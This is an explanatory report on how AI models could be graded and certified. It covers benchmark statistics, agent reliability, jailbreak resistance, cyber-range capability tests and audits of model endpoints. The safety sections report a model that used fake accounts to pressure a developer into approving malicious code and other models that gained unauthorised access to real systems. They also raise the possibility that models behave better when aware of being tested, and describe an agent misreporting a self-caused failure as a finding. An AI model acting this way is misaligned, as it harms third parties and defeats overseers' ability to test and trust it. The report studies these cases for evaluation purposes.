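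Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions. Only A is right on 30 of them, only B is right on another 20, and they do equally well on the other 450. A leads by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so its lead could easily be luck. The standard error would have been about 2.9 if each model had answered a different set of 500 questions.

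These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test might ask ten questions about each of 100 texts. If a model either understands a text and gets all ten right, or misunderstands it and gets all ten wrong, the 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 100. The real standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times what the simple formula gives. This is an extreme case, but *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that standard errors can be more than three times the usual published figure once researchers account for clusters of related questions. Asking the same question ten times also creates a cluster.

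Scores also vary between runs. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely word, but tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the computers are, can still change its answer.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems where automatic tests check whether the model's repair works. They collected 60,000 attempts from three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, so some published improvements of 2 or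 3 points may be noise.

According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement on this benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires 2 × (2.8 × s / d)² runs of each model, where s is the standard deviation between runs. When s is 1.5 points, the formula gives nearly the same numbers, 8.8 runs for 2 points and 35.3 for 1 point.

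Repeating a benchmark enough times to get a precise score can be expensive. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ran tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that cost an average of $26.54 per task (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). At that price, 36 runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $478,000 for each version of the model.

Running a model repeatedly on the same 500 questions reduces only the noise between runs. It can measure the model's score on those questions very precisely, but it doesn't make it any easier to predict how the model would do on new questions.

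*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points applies only to similar tasks, models and conditions. It adds that steady scores may only show that the scoring is stable, because a pass/fail test gives the same mark to very different attempts. Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, had several models each process an expense claim three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

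### Rare failures and long streaks

Suppose a grader runs 3,000 independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The grader can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%.

If a model never fails in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. For a grader who sends 3,000 different requests and sees no failures, the limit is 0.1%. If the grader had instead sent 300 different requests ten times each, and the model had treated every repeat alike, the limit would be 1%. Even 0.1% may be too high, because a service with that failure rate and a million requests a day would fail 1,000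 times a day.

The chance of a long run of successes is also easy to misjudge. A model that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of eight successes in a row if the runs are independent. This holds for eight different tasks picked at random, but may not hold for eight attempts at the same task. For example, one model might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both score 90%, but the chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 43% for the first model and 90% for the second. A firm that repeats the same few tasks all day would much prefer the second model, because it could find out which tasks the model fails and avoid using it for them.

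The company TinyFish reports that an agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on more than 60% of tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, when it tried each task once, but succeeded in all eight attempts less than 25% of the time. If the second figure was close to 25%, some tasks must have been much easier for the agent than others, because with a 60% chance on every task it would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2% of the time.

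### Prompts, tools and scoring code

A benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on its instructions, scaffold and settings, and on the program that marks the answers. The research group Epoch AI warns that so many choices affect the result that any two scores are hard to compare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Epoch found that scaffolds and model providers have an especially large effect. Even for GPQA Diamond, a well-established test of difficult science questions, software libraries differ in how they word the prompt and what temperature they use.

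In October 2024 Anthropic claimed a score of 65% on this test for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the difference to settings but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish them. A gap this large seems to have been unusual. For leading models released between 2023 and 2025, most of the GPQA scores developers reported closely matched Epoch AI's repeat tests. But multiple-choice questions are about the easiest thing to test consistently. Coding agents have far more settings, and Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers publish their scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts or tools.

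A change of scaffold can also make progress look greater than it was. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The software company MindStudio notes that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's chart compared it with older models tested in less favourable conditions. Using the adapter may well be fair, since customers' products can work the same way, but comparing the result with those older models' scores is less fair.

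Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, its own set of very hard math problems, at 43% in the three lower tiers and 40% in the top one. If a grade had required 70% on that version, a model that made no mistakes would have failed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch assessed eight other benchmarks in October 2026. It rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and didn't have enough information to judge the other four. The grain trade specifies the thickness of the metal in its sieves, and AI graders would need to specify their scoring code just as precisely.

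### How consistently agents work

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which mostly require research and handling files, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which the agent deals with an airline's customers. (τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.)

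Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of the instructions, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. With only five runs per task, luck can make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average, rather than 0.

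Consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The computing an agent used also varied a lot between runs of the same task, so a customer could find it hard to predict the bill.

Most agents handled broken tools and reformatted data well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. A grader who tests only one wording would overrate those agents.

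Recent models' confidence ratings are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they match the models' success rates more closely. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and gives every task a confidence rating of 80% is perfectly calibrated, and its owner still can't tell which tasks to check. The ratings also need discrimination, meaning that they are higher on the tasks the model gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

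Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy. The evidence is fairly thin, because 26 tasks can leave a standard error of almost 8 points for a model that succeeds 80% of the time, and each benchmark had only one scaffold. The models tested also predate GPT-6 and Fable 5.2. The methods will probably stay useful longer than the ranking, since a grader could repeat them on any new model.

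How consistent an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. As Rabanser and colleagues note, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A grading system could include a stricter class for unsupervised use.

### What the scores predict

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the property they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the benchmarks offered any evidence of validity, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.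 Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are rough, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also gives examples of how a test can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a school mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

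Capability tests may also distinguish between abilities less finely than their names imply. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capability. A "reasoning" benchmark's ranking of the models was often about as similar to a "knowledge" benchmark's ranking as to another "reasoning" benchmark's. A certificate that graded reasoning and knowledge separately could therefore be reporting much the same thing twice.

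This makes a single number for general capability look reasonable, and Epoch AI publishes one, the Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. But the index can hide differences that matter to buyers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

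Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, with one attempt at each and about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was studying.

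A month later, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index. A high place on the index therefore shows that a model is ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't show that a buyer can leave the model to do the work.

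A test as small as Epoch's October one also can't distinguish between models of similar capability. If the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of their average gap over 11 tasks would be about 7.5 points, so a 10-point lead could be due to chance.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. A software company that bought the top-ranked model could easily be disappointed, so a general grade might not help it much.

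### Shelf life

Benchmarks become obsolete much faster than corn grades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement of September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and says these scores are as high as the tests can measure. On Epoch's benchmark for the video game Slay the Spire, the best models took six months to go from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Epoch also removed the task of making a simple chart from its set of work tasks, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try.

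Once most models score above 95% on a benchmark, a fixed cutoff no longer separates them, though it can still serve as a minimum. A small business might find it useful to know that a cheap model passes a test that was difficult two years ago, just as most corn buyers need No. 2 corn, not the best. But the higher grades would need new questions every few months, even if nobody leaked the old ones.

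When a test gets new questions, its makers face the cotton trade's problem of keeping a standard the same while replacing the samples. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison on a small French website, reports that people were quoting a 66 to 61 win for Fable from an outdated version of an independent index. Both models scored 53 on the current version. Scores on Epoch's index also change. In October, the same two models scored 169 and 166, a few points higher than in Lee's analysis, presumably because Epoch had recalculated the index with new results. An AI grade would therefore need a version number and a date.

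To compare an old test with a new one, a grader has to run some of the same models on both. The grader can't do this with a model that its provider has retired and never released for download. A grader could keep a set of downloadable models as permanent references, much as USDA keeps reserve boxes of cotton, and check each new test against them. Those models would eventually be too weak to calibrate the highest classes, so the grader would have to keep adding stronger ones.

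### Which properties a grader could certify

A grader could certify speed and uptime now, because both can be timed directly. But they are properties of the provider's service and can change from hour to hour. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* describes two runs of the same Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified that scored 70.6 and 72.8. The typical delay was 0.6 seconds in one run and 3.9 seconds in the other. The grader would have to take measurements throughout the grading period, as grain inspectors sample a moving stream, and publish the slow results as well as the average. Uptime limits would also need a stated period. For example, 99.9% uptime over a 30-day month allows 43 minutes of downtime.

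Buyers already pay for speed as a separate quality. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. At normal speed, the model averaged 45 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests.

**Accuracy on a fixed task** is also ready for grading, if the grader fixes and publishes the version of the questions, the scaffold and the settings, and uses wide classes. Suppose that models' true scores are spread evenly, that each class covers ten points, and that scores vary between runs by 1.5 points, as on SWE-bench Verified. Two graders would disagree about the class 17% of the time if each ran the test once, and 6% of the time if each ran it nine times. Classes two points wide would mostly reflect noise unless the graders paid for many more runs.

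Graders could measure consistency for a named type of work, such as processing refunds, once they agreed on a test. The test would need many more than five runs per task and different wordings of the same request. The certificate should give the success rate alongside the consistency score, so that a model couldn't earn a good grade by always failing. Most buyers would find the share of tasks that a model completes eight times out of eight more meaningful than the consistency score (2p − 1)².

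A grader can test **calibration of confidence** wherever answers are clearly right or wrong, and recent models are fairly well calibrated. Calibration alone would make a poor grade factor, since a model can pass by always stating its average success rate. The grade would also need a minimum for discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. GAIA suggests that many current models would struggle to meet a minimum high enough to be useful.

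Nobody can yet grade general capability the way inspectors grade corn. The indexes show that the newest models are far ahead of those from two years ago, and buyers can use them to draw up a shortlist. The order of models near the top depends on which tasks the tester chose, so buyers would still have to try the shortlisted models on their own work.

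## Repeated measurement of models: safety

Graders can measure some kinds of safety much as they measure capability, by sending a model a fixed set of requests and counting the bad answers. Other kinds depend on how hard somebody tries to get bad answers from the model, or on how it responds in situations no tester has thought of.

### Refusing forbidden requests

The easiest safety property to measure is whether a model refuses requests that a published standard plainly forbids. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide and bad advice on health or money. Each trial is one request and one answer. Some requests are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

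MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts and 109 models across the whole family of AILuminate tests. With this many prompts, sampling error is small. A 1% violation rate measured on 10,000 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

Errors in judging the answers matter more. People can't read so many answers, so AILuminate uses a group of specially trained models to decide which ones break the standard, and people check a small share. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are violations, and the automated judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. The measured violation rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers will be false alarms. If a second grader's judge also misses 10% of violations but wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable answers, it will measure about 1.9%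 for the same model. With a limit of 2%, the model would fail with the first grader and pass with the second, and using more prompts wouldn't fix this.

A grader who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers and misses a share m of violations, the true rate is (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m). In this example, the true rate is (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1%. People can estimate f fairly quickly by rereading the flagged answers. Estimating m is slow because only about one in 970 of the answers the judge passed is a violation. Ghosh and colleagues list uncertainty about the evaluator among their benchmark's limitations. Anyone who grades AI models should publish the judge's error rates, just as USDA publishes how often a second cotton test agrees with the first.

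A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless. Some tests therefore include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. One of these, XSTest, is among the five tests in HELM Safety, a suite covered by Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). HELM Safety averages its tests into one score. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, which may be too close to show real differences. The corn inspectors' rule, that the worst factor decides the grade, would work better than an average, with one limit for violations and another for refusals of harmless requests.

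The refusal rate also depends on who is asking. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A grader who sends thousands of forbidden requests might well be put in that group, and would then measure a stricter model than most customers get. Filters outside the model affect the result too. AILuminate tests some systems with filters and others without, and Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two groups.

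### Resisting deliberate attack

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to give an answer it would normally refuse. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, which applies known attacks and uses the same grading rubric as its ordinary safety test. None of the 39 models MLCommons tested scored as well under attack as without one. Most had been rated "good" or "very good" in ordinary use. According to Stanford HAI, the attacks lowered nearly every system's score, and some fell by a full class or more on the five-class scale. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* identifies the models by number instead of name, so buyers can't use these results to choose one.

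How often attacks on a model succeed depends on the kind of attack. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate was higher in conversations for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (73%, up from 18%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (25%, up from 3%), but 35 points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that gave a single "attack success rate".

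The research group FAR.AI uses a more promising measure, the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports results for four models in August 2026. Breaking the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost under $300, and only $24 in Grok's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, below an estimated $14,000. Buyers can understand a measure in dollars, and a difference this large should remain clear despite considerable measurement error.

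But OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer could conclude that Sol was easy to break or among the hardest models to break, depending on whether they saw this result or the leaderboard. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI also tested the safeguards around it. Even at Astra's refusal rate, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries if attempts were independent, though the provider might close the account first.

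All of these numbers can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model blocks all 500 known attacks in June, and in July someone publishes a new one that works. The June score was accurate and the weights haven't changed, but now anybody can break the model. This doesn't happen with corn, because a new discovery doesn't increase the damage a grader measured.

Scores against old attacks also tend to improve because developers train their models to resist those attacks. OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is sensible, but a grade based on the same attacks would mostly show that OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about. The leaderboard's costs are similarly limited because they reflect only the cheapest attack the testers found. If testers break a model for $24, they have proved it can be done for that amount, but if they find nothing below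 $14,000, somebody else may still find an attack that costs $50.

### Dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model without safeguards could do for someone who wants to cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures one such capability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into by itself.

| 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
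| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and it averaged 22 steps per run.

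The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had a newer version of the same model a month later. The earlier version had succeeded in three of ten runs, and the newer one succeeded in six. That improvement could be luck, because three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. A grade given to "Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions.

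Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build and, unlike the earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in. Two models solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

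The conditions of the test matter a great deal when interpreting these numbers:

- The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.
- No security team was watching the network or responding. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection.
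- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they began more or less as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

A model's result also depends on how much computing the tester allows, so a failure may only show that the tester stopped too soon. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). For a set of shorter tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens, because with more the best models succeed too often for it to tell them apart. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but according to Thesis9 it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

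Graders also disagree about the same model. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In December the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened network in every completed run of the Zero Energy test. These findings could both be right, because no common standard defines "hardened", and in Zero Energy the model had a head start and no defenders to avoid. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra only 52% for evasion, which Zero Energy didn't test.

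The choice of tasks makes a similar difference. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

A scale of dangerous capability would keep needing new top classes, as other benchmarks do. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Later models exceeded that trend.

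Broad classes may still work. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its highest class for cyber capability, and the AI Security Institute says its own results support that rating. One of OpenAI's criteria is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

### Disposition

One of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests provided some unusually concrete evidence about the disposition of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's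 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

The rate in the institute's test was nine in 43, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of Claude models at work, mostly in tests and training. The search, which didn't cover the institute's test, found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 120 million records. Neither figure is a general rate of misconduct, because the first comes from one unusual test and the second includes a huge number of tasks in which a model had no opportunity to break into anything.

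The same outside partner built the tests that produced all four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. People can reasonably disagree about how much these cases show about what the models would do if they knew the targets were real.

The cases were hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three cases. It missed a batch containing the fourth, which Anthropic discovered while preparing records for an outside evaluator. In the larger search, a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by a first scan, so the result also depends on an automated judge.

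Suppose a model behaves badly half the time in one particular situation, and that situation comes up once in 10 million tasks. The overall rate is one in 20 million, so a tester who picks tasks at random needs about 60 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the bad behavior at least once. Almost all the difficulty is in thinking of the situation, because a tester who guesses it correctly needs only five runs for a 97% chance.

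A grain inspector can take a random sample because the whole lot is available. Safety testers have no complete list of the situations a model will face next year to sample from, and new tools and customers keep creating more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may have harmful tendencies that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find than the company expects. It also warns that tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger, which would make last year's model a poor guide to this year's.

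Even graders who agree on the measurements may disagree about what they mean. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested.

### The same answer can be harmless or harmful

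Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection to safety grades in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered without specifying how and where people will use the model.

Their best example is a phishing email, which tries to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to click a link. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse every such request, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

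Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, so a model that never wrote anything false could still help a disinformation campaign.

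If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better measurement can't solve the problem. A grader with a perfect judge and a million prompts would still have to decide whether the email counts as a violation, and either answer would be wrong for some users. Someone who wants to misuse a model can also leave out whatever would reveal their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners that block harmful links. OpenAI's practice partly supports them. The company offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, because a request alone often doesn't show whether the person making it is a defender or a criminal.

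Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some limits to their argument. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should always refuse to produce it, and the argument applies less strongly to accidents. The argument also doesn't cover the Mythos 5 case well, because the harm there came from actions the model chose while doing a legitimate task. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

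A grader can also specify the use that a grade covers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers who assess a self-driving car specify the roads, speed limits and weather it is meant for. An AI grade could likewise apply to "a customer-service assistant for a bank, in English, with these filters and no power to move money". Ghosh and colleagues already say that AILuminate's results apply only to particular hazards and uses. Narrower uses are easier to grade. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the extreme example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", which is safe however clever or malicious the model inside it is.

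Grading a model for its stated use works well for a bank that wants to know whether its own assistant will embarrass it or harm its customers. It does much less for the victim of a phishing email, because criminals don't keep to the stated use. It also doesn't work well for a model that anyone can download and adapt. Stated-use grades can protect buyers, but protecting everyone else will also require controls on who gets access and defences outside the model.

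### Verdicts

Graders could already certify a model's refusal of plainly forbidden requests, if the certificate specifies the model version, its filters and the type of account. Each grade should cover a wide enough range of scores to allow for the judge's errors, and no model should get a good grade if it also refuses many harmless requests.

Graders can rate a model's resistance to attack only as of a given date. The cost of breaking the model's defenses seems to be the best unit so far. The certificate should record how much effort the testers spent and expire within a few months, and the grader should be able to withdraw it the day a new attack works.

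Graders can certify that a model has at least a certain level of dangerous capability if they state the test's computing budget, starting access and defences. They shouldn't certify that a model lacks a dangerous capability just because it failed a test. Such grades would be more useful for deciding who may use a model, and with what safeguards, than for setting its price.

Nobody can grade a model's disposition yet, but a buyer can ask for its incident record. One confirmed case of serious misconduct should count against the model, as a piece of plastic counts against a cotton bale. A clean record is weak evidence of how the model will behave in new situations, so for now buyers should rely mostly on limiting what it can access.

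## Field audits of the models that providers serve

A certificate for a model is little use to an endpoint's customers if the provider runs a different model. Like the holder of a nickel warrant, the customer has a document but can't see the goods. However, every answer is a small sample of whatever the provider is running, and since 2024 researchers have worked out how to test those samples.

### Why the same model answers differently

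Many companies serve the same open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a model's answers can differ between providers. Some providers round the weights to fewer digits (quantization), which makes a model cheaper to run and sometimes worse. Providers also choose their own settings, such as the temperature or a penalty for repeating words, and usually don't publish them. Software faults can also change the answers without the provider knowing.

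Some providers also add hidden instructions to every request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the 75 endpoints it scanned on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, departed from the model's official prompt format. The researchers compared the number of tokens each provider reported with the number in the text they had sent. A constant surplus means that the provider added something.

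Finally, a provider can serve a smaller or older model and charge for the one it advertised. Many buyers might accept the other changes if they knew about them, but nobody would knowingly pay full price for a substitute model.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to check an endpoint against published weights:

1. Choose some prompts. They mostly used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, which the model had to continue.
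2. Run the published weights and collect about ten answers to each prompt, or 250 in all.
3. Collect the same number from the endpoint, asking for the same settings.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character. Average this count for pairs within the reference set, pairs within the endpoint's set, and pairs with one answer from each.
5. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. Averages of 20, 22 and 17, for example, give 20 + 22 − 34 = 8. If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero.
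6. Repeat the comparison 1,000 times with two sets that both come from the reference weights, to see how large a result chance can produce. Flag the endpoint if its result is larger than 95% of these.

Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, so the test also works for tasks such as drafting emails.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate for compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the kind of swap that would save a provider the most money.

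They then audited 31 endpoints that nine providers used to serve Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights by more than chance would explain. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, but no provider saw the results before publication.) Only two providers had disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

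Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers seemed to vary less than they should have, which a different temperature setting could also cause. Flagging a model as different is also only weak evidence that its quality is poor. On programming tasks, the measured difference between two versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

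### Audits of resellers

Resellers seem to be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell well-known models without documenting where their access comes from. These services often sell in countries where the developer doesn't. The researchers found 17 of them, which had been used for 187 academic papers, and examined eight models at each of three services.

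Their identity test asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. On endpoints where they knew the true model, the test gave 3% false alarms and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors can't easily explain so many mismatches. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was newer or larger than the advertised model, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting.

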